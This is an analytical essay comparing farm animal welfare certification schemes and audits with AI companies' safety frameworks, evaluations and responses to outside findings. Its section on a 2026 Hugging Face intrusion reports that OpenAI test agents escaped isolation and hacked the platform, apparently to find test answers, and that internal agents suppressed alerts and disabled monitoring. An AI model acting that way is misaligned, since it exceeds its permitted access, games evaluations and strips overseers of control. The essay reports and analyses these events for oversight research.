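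Arla demanded corrections sooner than officials did. It typically gave farmers seven days to deal with dirty cattle, while officials gave them 30. Arla also recorded that farmers had fixed everything in 89 percent of cases with faults, compared with 42 percent for officials. But in 64 percent of its cases with faults, Arla followed up on paper by having the farmer sign a certificate that the work was done. When officials followed up on paper, they asked for evidence such as a photo or a vet's certificate. Arla's higher rate may therefore include corrections that nobody checked.

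Neither Arla nor the officials punished farms often. Arla temporarily refused milk from eight farms, and officials issued formal orders in 9 percent of the cases where they found faults. A farmer could also end Arla's follow-up by switching to another dairy company, but the law applied no matter who bought the milk.

Every farm in the Swedish study belonged to at least one private scheme, so the researchers couldn't tell whether certified farms did better than uncertified ones. But officials found about half as many faults on organic farms as on conventional ones. As in Britain, farmers choose to go organic, so the difference could be due to the kind of farmer who joins as much as to the scheme itself.

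### What the successes share

The beef plants and the egg farms showed the clearest improvements over time. At both, auditors repeatedly counted something about the animals themselves, so managers could see whether they were doing better than the year before. The counts were also easy to interpret, since a missed shot or a bald hen is bad in itself. AI evaluators often lack such a measure, as Anthropic found with its quick tests of biological knowledge.

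Most of the changes were also cheap, and some of them paid for themselves. Calmer handling means fewer bruises on beef, and hens with poor feathers eat more. An audit can be effective when it draws attention to a problem that a firm would benefit from fixing anyway. These results are much weaker evidence that audits can bring about changes that keep costing money, such as giving each animal more space, which many labels don't require.

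Pressure also came from outside the audited firms. The beef plants could lose a huge customer, and the egg farmers expected a ban on beak trimming. Grandin's data suggest that the threat of losing business mattered more than the written standard. The trade body's guidelines were already two years old when McDonald's began its audits, and managers became serious only after a large plant lost its place as a supplier. McDonald's had unusual power as a buyer, and it isn't obvious that any customer has as much power over AI companies.

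The beef audits would not meet several of the standards that people now propose for AI evaluators. McDonald's employed the auditors, gave notice of visits and kept the names of the plants out of the published results. But the plants didn't choose or pay the auditors, so an auditor who failed a plant didn't risk losing that plant's business. This supports the view that audits work better when the audited firm doesn't control the auditor, and it suggests that a customer can sometimes provide that independence.

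The beef case also counts against the strongest version of Farm Forward's argument, that private schemes reduce pressure on governments. The USDA hired its 18 extra vets three years after McDonald's audits began, when scores at the audited plants were already high. The vets found many of the remaining problems at smaller plants that no restaurant company audited.

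## What welfare labels left unchanged

An American egg farm can score 100 percent on the United Egg Producers audit while keeping every hen in a cage for her whole laying life, with no nest, perch or litter to scratch in, because the trade body's standard for caged hens doesn't require them. A high score there mostly means that the farm followed the rules for cages, whereas at the beef plants auditors counted missed stunning shots, so a better score meant that fewer cattle suffered.

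### What a perfect score allows

United Egg Producers' guidelines let farms remove up to a third of each hen's upper beak, with a hot blade if the chick is no more than ten days old. Farms may also make the whole flock moult at once by shortening the hours of light and switching the hens to a feed for non-laying birds, but not by withdrawing feed. The guidelines allow the flock's average weight to fall by as much as 25 percent. They have no rule against killing male chicks at the hatchery.

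The trade body also has a cage-free standard, which requires much that its cage standard leaves out. Under *Animal Husbandry Guidelines for U.S. Egg Laying Flocks* (2010), cage-free hens must have nests, six inches of perch each and litter on at least 15 percent of the floor. They must also have at least 144 square inches each, more than twice the 67 that a caged white hen gets.

The industry has a reason for each practice it permits. It credits cages with ending most of the diseases of the 1940s, when backyard flocks could lose 40 percent of their birds in a year. It says that trimming beaks reduces pecking and cannibalism, and that moulting lets a flock live for 110 weeks or longer instead of 75 to 85. Some of these trade-offs may be right, but an auditor who checks floor space and paperwork can't tell whether they are, and the guidelines mention feather scoring only as an option. British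 assessors scored feathers on every farm they visited, so they could see whether the hens were doing better.

As in the Illinois audits, an auditor who checks an AI company against its own safety framework has no reason to mark the company down for a risk the framework leaves out.

### How the egg standard changed

United Egg Producers launched its certification in April 2002 and raised the minimum space in five steps. The table compares the rules at launch with two later editions.

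| | Launch, 2002 | 2010 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space per white hen | 56 sq in | 67 sq in | 67 sq in |
| Space per brown hen | 63 sq in | 76 sq in | 76 sq in |
| Pass mark | Not given | 85% (170 of 200 points) | 90% |
| Withdrawing feed to force a moult | Allowed until 2006 | Automatic fail | Automatic fail |
| Beak trimming | Allowed | Allowed, with a second trim if the beak grows back | Allowed, with a second trim only if other measures against pecking fail |
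| Company's compliance reports | Not given | Monthly | Quarterly |

According to the trade body's documents, space for white hens rose by a fifth under the scheme, and farms had to end the practice of starving flocks for four to 14 days to make them moult. On these two points, the documents contradict Farm Forward's claim that the scheme "fails even to raise the floor of animal welfare". But the guidelines don't state how much room hens had before 2002, so the first step in the space requirement may only have matched what many farms already did.

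The extra space was also expensive, because a barn that held 100,000 white hens at 56 square inches each can hold only about 84,000 at 67. This is better evidence than the beef plants provide that a private scheme can bring about a change with ongoing costs. But egg prices may rise if nearly every producer keeps fewer hens, so the producers may not have borne the whole cost.

The change was also slow. The minimum space per hen reached 67 square inches only for chicks hatched after April 2008. That figure is the bottom of the range in the research the guidelines cite. Some moulted hens from earlier hatches could have lived with less space than that until 2010. The early minimums were also averages for a whole barn, so individual cages could be more crowded. The minimum has not risen since it reached 67 square inches.

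According to its 2010 guidelines, the scheme covered more than 80 percent of US eggs. United Egg Producers' *The Unscrambled Egg* (2024) gives a figure of more than 90 percent. Farm Forward wrote that the label appears on over 85 percent of egg cartons, but United Egg Producers' figures count eggs produced under the programme, and its guidelines don't require companies to print the logo.

The same brochure claims that all state laws on cage-free housing are based on the trade body's standards. The claim holds at least for floor space in California, where the state Department of Food and Agriculture's *Animal Care Program Guidance* uses the minimums from the trade body's 2017 cage-free guidelines. This supports Bollard's argument that private rules can become law, although the rules California adopted were the ones for cage-free hens.

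### The "Animal Care Certified" label

The scheme's seal originally read "Animal Care Certified". In June 2003 Compassion Over Killing, an animal rights group now called Animal Outlook, complained about the seal to the Better Business Bureau, which runs the advertising industry's self-regulatory system. The group also complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. It had recently filmed a certified farm in Maryland.

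The bureau's advertising division ruled against the egg producers that November, and its review board rejected their appeal in 2004. The board found that shoppers could reasonably take the seal to mean that hens got more humane care than the guidelines required. Weise's *Egg carton ad targeted* quotes Mitch Head, a spokesman for the producers, who called the standards "a giant leap forward" and said the logo showed that a producer was following industry standards. Both sides could be right, because a standard can improve on earlier practice and still fall well short of what "animal care" suggests to a shopper.

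The producers didn't do enough to comply with the ruling, so the advertising division referred the case to the FTC in July 2004. The producers then agreed to replace the seal with one reading "United Egg Producers Certified" and a line stating that the eggs complied with the trade body's guidelines. Staff of the Federal Trade Commission (2005) wrote to the trade body that this dealt with the deception and that they would not recommend enforcement. Their letter was not a formal ruling on whether the old seal had broken the law. Cartons with the old seal had to be off the shelves by the end of March 2006.

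The attorneys general of Alaska, 15 other states and the District of Columbia concluded that United Egg Producers' seal had misled shoppers, according to the Alaska Department of Law's *United Egg Producers Run "A-Fowl" of Consumer Protection Laws* (2006). United Egg Producers agreed neither to use the seal again nor to misrepresent how farms cared for hens, but denied that it had ever misled anyone. Its spokesman had said earlier that the dispute was hurting business, according to Packaging World's *Egg producers change seal*.

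The advertising industry's own board had reached the right answer, but the producers changed the seal only after a government agency got involved. The new wording did not improve how the hens were treated. The ban on withdrawing feed took effect during the same months, but the trade body had adopted it in 2005, after its scientific committee reviewed university research on other methods.

Part of the remedy may since have lapsed. The 2010 guidelines required the line about compliance to appear next to the logo, but the 2025 guidelines require only a web address. Shoppers therefore see less on the carton to suggest that "certified" refers to the egg industry's own rules.

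### Passing with 85 percent

American Humane's *Laying Hens- Cage Free Animal Welfare Standards Audit Tool* (2021) requires a farm to earn 85 percent of the available points and meet every mandatory item to be American Humane Certified. This differs somewhat from the common criticism that a farm can earn the label by meeting only 85 percent of the standards. A farm that scores below 100 percent must also submit a plan for fixing the remaining faults and later a report confirming that it has fixed them.

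Because items carry different weights, a farm can earn 85 percent of the points while meeting much more or much less than 85 percent of the standards. The tool's worked example has 84 items worth 898 points. Five are worth 50 points each, and 46 are worth only 3. A farm could miss 44 of the 3-point items, more than half the list, and still pass if none was mandatory, but it would fail if it missed three of the 50-point items.

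The weights also favor written policies over records of how the hens fared. A company policy on animal welfare and a code of conduct for workers earn 25 points each, while a year of production records, including how many hens died or fell ill, earns 3. The welfare policy has to protect workers who report abuse, so it could be useful, but a farm can write one without changing how it treats its hens.

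American Humane's standard for cage-free hens doesn't require access to the outdoors. Its minimums for litter and perches match those in the cage-free guidelines of United Egg Producers, a trade body, and a farm can earn both certificates through one audit. A shopper who chooses American Humane's cage-free eggs over those certified by United Egg Producers may be getting eggs from hens kept in much the same conditions.

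### What shoppers think the labels mean

In September 2021 the polling company YouGov surveyed 1,219 American adults online for Farm Forward, which published the results in *Humanewashing's Effect on Consumers* (2021). The survey covered American Humane Certified, One Health Certified and Global Animal Partnership's general label, along with claims such as "cage-free". YouGov asked people what they thought each label meant and what it should mean. None of the labels guarantees any of the conditions in the table.

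| Share who thought the label meant that | Global Animal Partnership | American Humane | One Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals lived on pasture | 33% | 32% | 30% |
| Animals had consistent access to the outdoors | 39% | 38% | 37% |
| Farms made no physical changes to animals, such as removing horns | 40% | 41% | 42% |

"Cage-free" caused more confusion. The term means only that hens don't live in cages, but about 47 percent thought it meant that hens had consistent access to the outdoors, and 38 percent thought it meant that hens spent their whole lives on pasture.

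Farm Forward concluded that Americans largely cannot tell meaningful labels from empty ones. The nearly identical figures for three quite different schemes support this. But on each point in the table, most people did not hold the mistaken belief. Some of those who did may have been guessing from the word "humane" or a picture on the label, because few shoppers have read a welfare standard.

One question was also badly worded. It asked whether the labels meant that animals were not "genetically modified to grow unnaturally quickly", and Farm Forward counted agreement as a mistake. Farm Forward meant selective breeding, but it concedes in a footnote that farm animals are not genetically engineered in the usual sense, so someone who agreed may have known that.

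People who bought humane-labelled products at least monthly were more often wrong about the labels than people who never bought them. For example, 39 percent of regular buyers thought the Global Animal Partnership label guaranteed that animals lived continuously on pasture, compared with 20 percent of people who never bought humane-labelled products. Farm Forward takes this as a sign that conscientious shoppers are the most deceived, but people who never buy these products may have been more willing to say they didn't know.

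Farm Forward had already turned against certification when it paid for this survey, and it knew of almost no earlier research on particular welfare certificates. The older polls it cites cover other questions. The ASPCA found that 65 percent of people thought "free range" animals spent most of their time on pasture. Consumer Reports, which tests products for shoppers and has no stake in a welfare scheme, found in 2014 that 75 percent wanted humane labels to guarantee that animals had not lived in cages. That poll measured what people want from labels, so it can't confirm how many misunderstand them. The 2021 survey also left out the United Egg Producers seal, which covers far more eggs than any of the others.

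### Hidden cameras on RSPCA Assured farms

A strict standard helps animals only if farms follow it. In June 2024 Animal Rising published footage from 45 farms that it believed were in the RSPCA Assured scheme, and said it had found suffering on every one. Ayesha Smart, a barrister who supported the campaign, counted 280 breaches of legal standards and 94 of welfare codes, according to her chambers, 33 Bedford Row. Dead and dying animals left in barns were among the worst and most frequent breaches.

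The scheme sent its own assessors to investigate. They found that eight of the farms were not members and identified three other members that the activists had mistaken for different farms, which left 40 to visit. The RSPCA reports that assessors found 90 breaches of its standards at 22 of these farms. The scheme expelled three members and sanctioned nine, with penalties ranging from advice and formal warnings to extra visits. The Scottish Farmer had earlier reported two members removed and five sanctioned.

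The RSPCA says most of the allegations "were not evident on investigation". They could still be true, because an assessor who arrives after the filming can't see what happened on the day. In a separate case, RSPCA Assured's *Pig farm investigation* describes an unannounced visit within 24 hours of receiving footage. The assessor found clean, active pigs with plenty of straw, but the producer group later cancelled the farm's membership.

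The RSPCA also hired Crowe, an accounting firm, to review the scheme. Crowe chose 225 sites at random for unannounced visits and completed 200. It found 294 breaches and concluded that the scheme was "operating effectively". The scheme has more than 500 standards for each species. About half the sites had no breaches, and 93 percent had fewer than five.

The farms the activists picked were somewhat worse than those in Crowe's random sample, but breaches were common in both groups. Assessors found at least one breach on 55 percent of the farms in the investigation, compared with about 50 percent of the random sample. The average was 2.3 breaches per farm in the first group and 1.5 in the second.

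The breach counts are a poor measure of how much animals suffered, because the scheme didn't grade breaches by severity. A farm that broke one rule out of 500 would be 99.8 percent compliant, whether it was missing a form or had left dying hens in a barn. The RSPCA says many of the breaches Crowe found were minor or administrative. The Grocer reported that salmon farms had the most breaches on average, largely because of missing welfare data and paperwork that Crowe couldn't verify.

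Crowe also reported that its surprise visits found no wider welfare problems than the scheme's regular visits did. This suggests that farms weren't hiding much when they had advance notice. But if a worker hits an animal only when nobody is watching, an assessor will miss it on either kind of visit. Activists' footage can prove that abuse happened but not how common it is, because activists choose which farms to film and which clips to publish.

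### What the scheme changed afterwards

The RSPCA accepted all 20 of Crowe's recommendations, including one to grade breaches by severity. Its chief executive, Chris Sherwood, told The Grocer that farm visits would rise from one a year to three or four. The scheme later said it was working towards tripling its unannounced visits (Plant Based News, *RSPCA Under Mounting Pressure To Drop Welfare Label Following New Investigation*). In its own description of its assessments, RSPCA Assured still promises only one full visit a year.

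The RSPCA said it was exploring body-worn cameras for assessors and more CCTV on members' sites. Its *Trustees' Report and Accounts 2024* still described this as a question of feasibility. Some accounts make the plan sound more definite than it was.

Someone also has to watch the camera footage. In December 2024 Animal Rising released footage from three slaughterhouses and a salmon site linked to the scheme. The scheme says it was already using CCTV to monitor slaughter plants. It suspended the three slaughterhouses and later expelled one. It let the other two back in with formal warnings, six extra unannounced visits over a year and monthly reports on any welfare incidents caught on CCTV. The RSPCA says that none of the cattle or sheep in the footage, and none of the animals at one of the sites, were part of the scheme.

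The scheme kept growing despite all this. Sixty campaign groups called for the RSPCA to end it in 2024, but the number of animals it covered rose by an estimated 8 percent between 2024 and the end of 2025. By then the scheme covered 26 percent of farmed animals in the UK, according to RSPCA Assured's *Together, we're improving the lives of farmed animals*. In October 2026 it began its largest in-store campaign yet, with the retailer OurCoop, according to Retail Times' *RSPCA Assured launches biggest ever in-store campaign with OurCoop* (2026).

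The scheme has also kept adding requirements, though not always on time. A delayed rule on daylight at popholes, the openings through which free-range hens go outside, was due to apply from 1 December 2026, according to FarmingUK's *RSPCA Assured sets December date for delayed pophole daylight rule* (2026). Concerns remained that the rule would stress the birds.

Undercover filming has continued too. In November 2026 the vegan charity Viva! published *Investigation* (2026), with covert footage from an RSPCA Assured free-range egg farm. The same month, the Animal Justice Project released footage from ten British dairy farms in assurance schemes run by the dairy company Arla. Montague (2026) reports in *Udder disgrace at Morrisons* that an animal welfare specialist who reviewed the footage for the campaigners counted more than 360 potential breaches, including 50 cases of lameness.

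FarmingUK's *Arla and Tesco suspend dairy farms after shocking welfare allegations* (2026) reported that Arla stopped collecting milk over failings it had confirmed and that the supermarket Tesco suspended farms. Like McDonald's, both companies could punish a farm by refusing to buy from it. McDonald's acted on its own auditors' findings, but Arla and Tesco acted after activists had secretly filmed the farms.

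## Whether AI companies keep their frameworks and act on findings

The egg industry's standard permits cages, and activists say that farms in the RSPCA's scheme break its stricter standard. An AI company's safety framework may likewise require too little, or the company may not follow it. Each AI company also writes its own framework and can change it when a promise becomes hard to keep, whereas a single egg farm that can't give its hens the required space can't rewrite the trade body's guidelines.

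### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic used to call its Responsible Scaling Policy "a public commitment" not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) explained what Anthropic would do if a model became dangerous before the safeguards were ready.

If a new model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon, it would need what Anthropic calls ASL-3 protections, which cover both misuse and theft by criminals. If these weren't ready, Anthropic could use a temporary substitute that gave the same level of protection, such as blocking some answers. Without one, it would withdraw the model from use, or delete it if the weakness was in security. Anthropic wrote that it would also "pause training" of other models at least as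 capable until it had "implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

In a footnote, Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. GovAI notes that the first version of the policy had allowed something similar only in an "extreme emergency", and that Anthropic broadened the exception in the second. Anthropic had therefore weakened its promise 16 months before dropping it.

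Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead or if all its closest rivals can show that they have contained the risk.

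| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Required security isn't ready | Pause training of equally capable models | No general promise to pause |
| Protection against theft by hostile states | Required for models that dramatically speed up AI progress | Recommended to the whole industry |
| ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Required, whatever rivals do |
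| Public account of risk | Summaries of reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Report every three to six months, covering some internal models too |
| Outside review | Experts' input, plus a yearly check on procedure | The same yearly check, plus a full review if a model is highly capable and the public report is heavily redacted |
| Better safeguards at a rival | No promise to match them | Significant effort to match them if the cost is similar |

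Anthropic's main reason was that a careful company pausing alone would let careless ones set the pace. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also doubted that it could meet its own future requirements alone. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic had left the policy's highest safety levels mostly undefined, so it could have kept its promise by making them easy to reach, but it decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

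According to GovAI, Anthropic's old policy also gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

One threshold was for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a much higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic still did some of this work, publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

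In May 2025, the month it first activated its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic removed the requirement that the security standard cover sophisticated insiders. It explained that the dangers in question didn't depend much on theft by a few employees.

The timing doesn't settle why Anthropic made these changes, though it looks bad. A company that wants to avoid a burden will change a rule just before it applies, but so will a company that is learning, because it finds out most about a threshold when its models get close. Better evidence of learning would be a company that reached a threshold, found its rule too lenient and tightened it to its own disadvantage.

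GovAI's researchers disliked version 3.0 at first but became more positive. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also stress that Anthropic didn't lower any existing protections. They still worry that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

The changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists four more updates between April and July 2026. Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. It also added that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where no commitment requires a pause. But in July it dropped the requirement that all staff with regular clearance see the full Risk Report, and now requires only that at least 200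 employees see it. Anthropic had been relying partly on staff who saw the full report to object if the public version left out something important.

Over nine versions of its framework, Anthropic has taken on more duties to explain its decisions and given up most of its duty to stop. This record doesn't clearly support either Anthropic's case for flexible rules or its critics' suspicions.

Anthropic's record of following the policy is thinner. In 2024 it reviewed its own conduct and reported that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of other tests. It judged the added risk to be minimal, and then doubled the interval between rounds. A farm that was late for its audit couldn't choose to be audited half as often, but few farms would have published the lapse. The yearly outside check covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes",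 so it is closer to an audit of a farm's paperwork than to an inspection of its animals.

### Revisions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI made its framework more permissive in April 2025. It had ruled out releasing any model that posed more than a "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). Under the revised version, it could release a "high risk" model after taking steps to reduce the danger, and would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The change for "high risk" models may be smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards.

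The revision also made some duties clearer. OpenAI reduced its risk levels to two, High and Critical, and tied each to specific commitments. But it removed persuasion from the framework and left it to other policies, such as its restrictions on political campaigning.

A year later, in May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document explaining how it meets legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework has risk tiers for "harmful manipulation" and for loss of control. Manipulation is related to persuasion, though not quite the same, and the sequence suggests that a law can restore protection that a company has dropped from its voluntary rules.

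Five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, Google DeepMind announced a new threshold for models that could change people's beliefs and behaviour on a harmful scale (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*). The company also extended its safety reviews, previously required only before external launches, to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. In April 2026 it added lower warning levels in some areas, to catch less extreme risks sooner.

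The same announcement describes "sharpened" definitions of the critical levels, which might let some models stay below a threshold they would once have crossed. It doesn't mention any loosening, but a company would be unlikely to announce that. GovAI had feared that rivals would use Anthropic's February rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Google DeepMind's April update doesn't do this, at least as the company describes it.

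### Scorecards

One team of researchers scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. The team acknowledged that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Its more serious complaint was that vague commitments made it hard to predict what a company would do. A company can hardly break commitments that vague, so a good record of keeping them wouldn't show much.

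Another team graded companies' conduct up to the end of 2024 against eight voluntary commitments they had made to the White House. OpenAI scored 83 percent and Apple 13 percent. The two scorecards aren't comparable, because the first measures how good companies' promises are and the second measures whether companies kept fairly general ones. Members of the Frontier Model Forum and the companies that signed earliest did better on the second. British farms in assurance schemes also did better than other farms, but in both cases the more careful farms or companies may have been more likely to join.

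### Whether model reports support their conclusions

A company's report on a new model usually has to persuade readers that the model is safe enough. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It checked each test of chemical or biological knowledge against STREAM, a list of the details that outsiders need to judge a test.

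Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met at least partly by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. No report gave a sample question, a full account of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or a concrete result that would have changed the company's conclusion. The last omission matters most because a virology quiz score, unlike a count of missed stunning shots, can't count for or against a model without a set limit.

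Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, they found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. One of the human scores came from a harder version of the test, so the comparison isn't exact. Google DeepMind had concluded that the model lacked dangerous abilities in this area. That may have been right, since answering questions is much easier than making a weapon, but readers of the report couldn't tell how strong the results were.

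OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59 percent on a version of a virology troubleshooting test where they had to pick one correct answer. The test's designers later used a harder version that required every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent to o1's 35, an improvement the easier version had hidden. Scoring rules can make an even larger difference. Google DeepMind once reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then recalculated it to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72.

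Reed and colleagues picked these reports because they were among the most detailed, so an average report would probably have done worse. But all three came out before STREAM, so the companies weren't ignoring a standard they had accepted. The researchers sent their assessments to the companies and considered any objections.

A broader 2026 study, *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, covers 75 model reports and identifies who ran 519 evaluations. The companies ran about 353 of them (68 percent) themselves. An internal test can be sound, but if its report omits the details listed in the STREAM checklist, outsiders have little besides the company's word to judge it by.

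### When outsiders find a problem

Outside researchers also publish findings about AI models, and the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* asks whether companies act on them. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 1,120 separate findings and narrowed them down in two steps:

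- They kept 211 adverse findings that rested on evidence about an identifiable model or developer and might point to a credible hazard under AI companies' own frameworks.
- Of these, 179 also met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.

They then looked for a company response to each of the 179 findings. A response counted only if the company had publicly described a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding. The measure also had to be proportionate to the risk. They found no such response for 154 findings, or 86 percent.

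The companies may still have acted on some of those 154 findings. Evaluators often share results privately, so a company may fix a flaw before anyone publishes it. It may announce a new safeguard without crediting the outsider, or keep quiet because the details would help an attacker. It may also have replaced the model, or had good reasons to think the finding was wrong. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154, they would have acted on 57 percent of the significant findings, and the public record would be the same.

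The 14 percent with a public response is therefore closer to a minimum, and even that depends on the announced measures being real and effective. The study's firmer result is that outsiders usually can't tell whether a company has acted. Casper and colleagues found some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and binding action in only one case.

Researchers who compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance concluded that AI needs formal arrangements, modelled on those sectors, for access, company responses, correction of problems, verification and follow-up. AI evaluators can often find a fault, but they rarely have the power to make a company respond or to return and check the fix.

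Farm schemes have weaker versions of most of these arrangements, such as deadlines for fixing problems and repeat visits. Yet most would do badly on the Belfer Center test, because farms seldom tell the public what an auditor found or how they fixed it. Farms do have an outside body, which AI companies mostly lack, that keeps a case open until it receives some proof that the problem was fixed. That proof can be weak, as when Arla accepted a farmer's signature.

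### The intrusion into Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 tested OpenAI's framework. OpenAI was measuring the hacking abilities of experimental models running as agents, which can carry out tasks with little human direction. The agents got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Hugging Face concluded that they had been looking for the answers to the hacking test.

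OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before the company deploys a model with High capability, and also during development if the model is Critical. The July agents were still in testing. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had rated its previous models High, and Astra, a stronger model then in development, had no part in the intrusion. If the agents' models were also rated High, the framework didn't require safeguards during their development.

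The framework did include safeguards against misalignment, where a model acts against its developer's intentions. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 revision, points out that hacking ability was the only category that triggered these safeguards. It adds that OpenAI hadn't specified how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI could therefore argue that it had followed its framework, much as a farm with caged hens can pass its audit. Critics could reply that any adequate safeguard would have stopped the agents.

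OpenAI announced the intrusion on 21 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) followed on 26 August, along with a technical report and a separate investigation by METR, an outside evaluator. The public usually learns far less about a failed farm audit. OpenAI said the incident hadn't affected customer data, while Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets. Both statements can be true if each company meant its own customers.

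In early October, OpenAI also reported that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent OpenAI a subpoena on 30 September and sued the company on 16 November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that about 700 agents carried out an attack lasting roughly two and a half days. It accuses OpenAI of ignoring warning signs, monitoring its experiments poorly and misleading the public about safety. The state also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

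The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public. If so, outsiders relying on OpenAI's published record would have badly underestimated how often this happened, although some of the unpublished incidents may have been trivial and the total depends on what counts as losing control. The fuller number came out only after the state had begun to investigate.

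The court has not yet ruled on any of this. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit seems to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July.

California is suing under its Unfair Competition Law, which covers business practices in general, and under its public nuisance rules. State attorneys general also relied on consumer protection law when they concluded that the "Animal Care Certified" seal on eggs had misled shoppers. In both disputes, officials could test a company's voluntary claims about its own conduct, even without a law that set the standard itself. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but it could also lead them to promise less.

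The size of any penalty is very uncertain. The state wants $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation. The total would be $270,000 if a court counted only 54 undisclosed incidents, or $5 billion if it counted a million misled customers. The state also wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged practices and to change how it works.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks after the incident. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 20 August, according to the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI запроваджує нові запобіжні заходи після витоку даних Hugging Face* (Сизов, 2026). On 7 August OpenAI also announced that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra and was pausing any internal work on the model that didn't yet meet stricter security rules.

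The Astra decision is the clearest case here of a framework leading a company to halt something. OpenAI applied a threshold it had written in advance and acted on its doubts without waiting for proof. But the framework may not have been the only reason. OpenAI announced the decision 17 days after it disclosed the intrusion, when any company would have been under pressure to look careful. OpenAI denied that its new safeguards were a direct response to the incident and said they were partly due to Astra's abilities.

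OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to its computing load, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. By contrast, most beef plants had needed only a few hundred or a few thousand dollars to fix their stunning. An AI company can evidently accept a large continuing burden for safety, but OpenAI did so after its agents had broken into another company.

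OpenAI began to rewrite its framework in the same month. Accounts also differed on who would apply it. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company insisted that the team still existed.

By November, OpenAI was monitoring most uses of its models, including every internal use that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). It had concluded that isolated test environments alone couldn't contain its most capable models. These are the company's own descriptions of its fixes, so for now they provide about as much evidence as the certificates that Arla's farmers sign.

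## How welfare auditors came to depend on the firms they audit

Most certified farms get some outside check, unlike OpenAI's repairs. But auditors can come to serve the firms they check without being bribed. Farmers may help write the rules that auditors apply, farmers' fees may keep the scheme running, and a scheme that fails too many farms may lose them to a rival.

### Farmers on the committees

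FARM, the American dairy programme, covers nearly all of the country's milk. In *Exploring the legitimacy of industry-led farm animal welfare governance*, Kuo, Weary and colleagues (2025) used public documents to work out who writes FARM's rules, and compared the programme with the Canadian system. In Canada, a national council writes a code of practice, and the dairy farmers' own organisation turns the code into a checklist for auditors.

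| | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Who drafts the rules | Farmer Advisory Council (100% farmers), Animal Care Task Force (26%), Animal Health and Well-Being Committee (60%) | Code committee that includes six farmers, four government representatives and one from an animal welfare organisation |
| Who gives final approval | The trade body's board (65% farmers) | For the audit criteria, the dairy farmers' own board |
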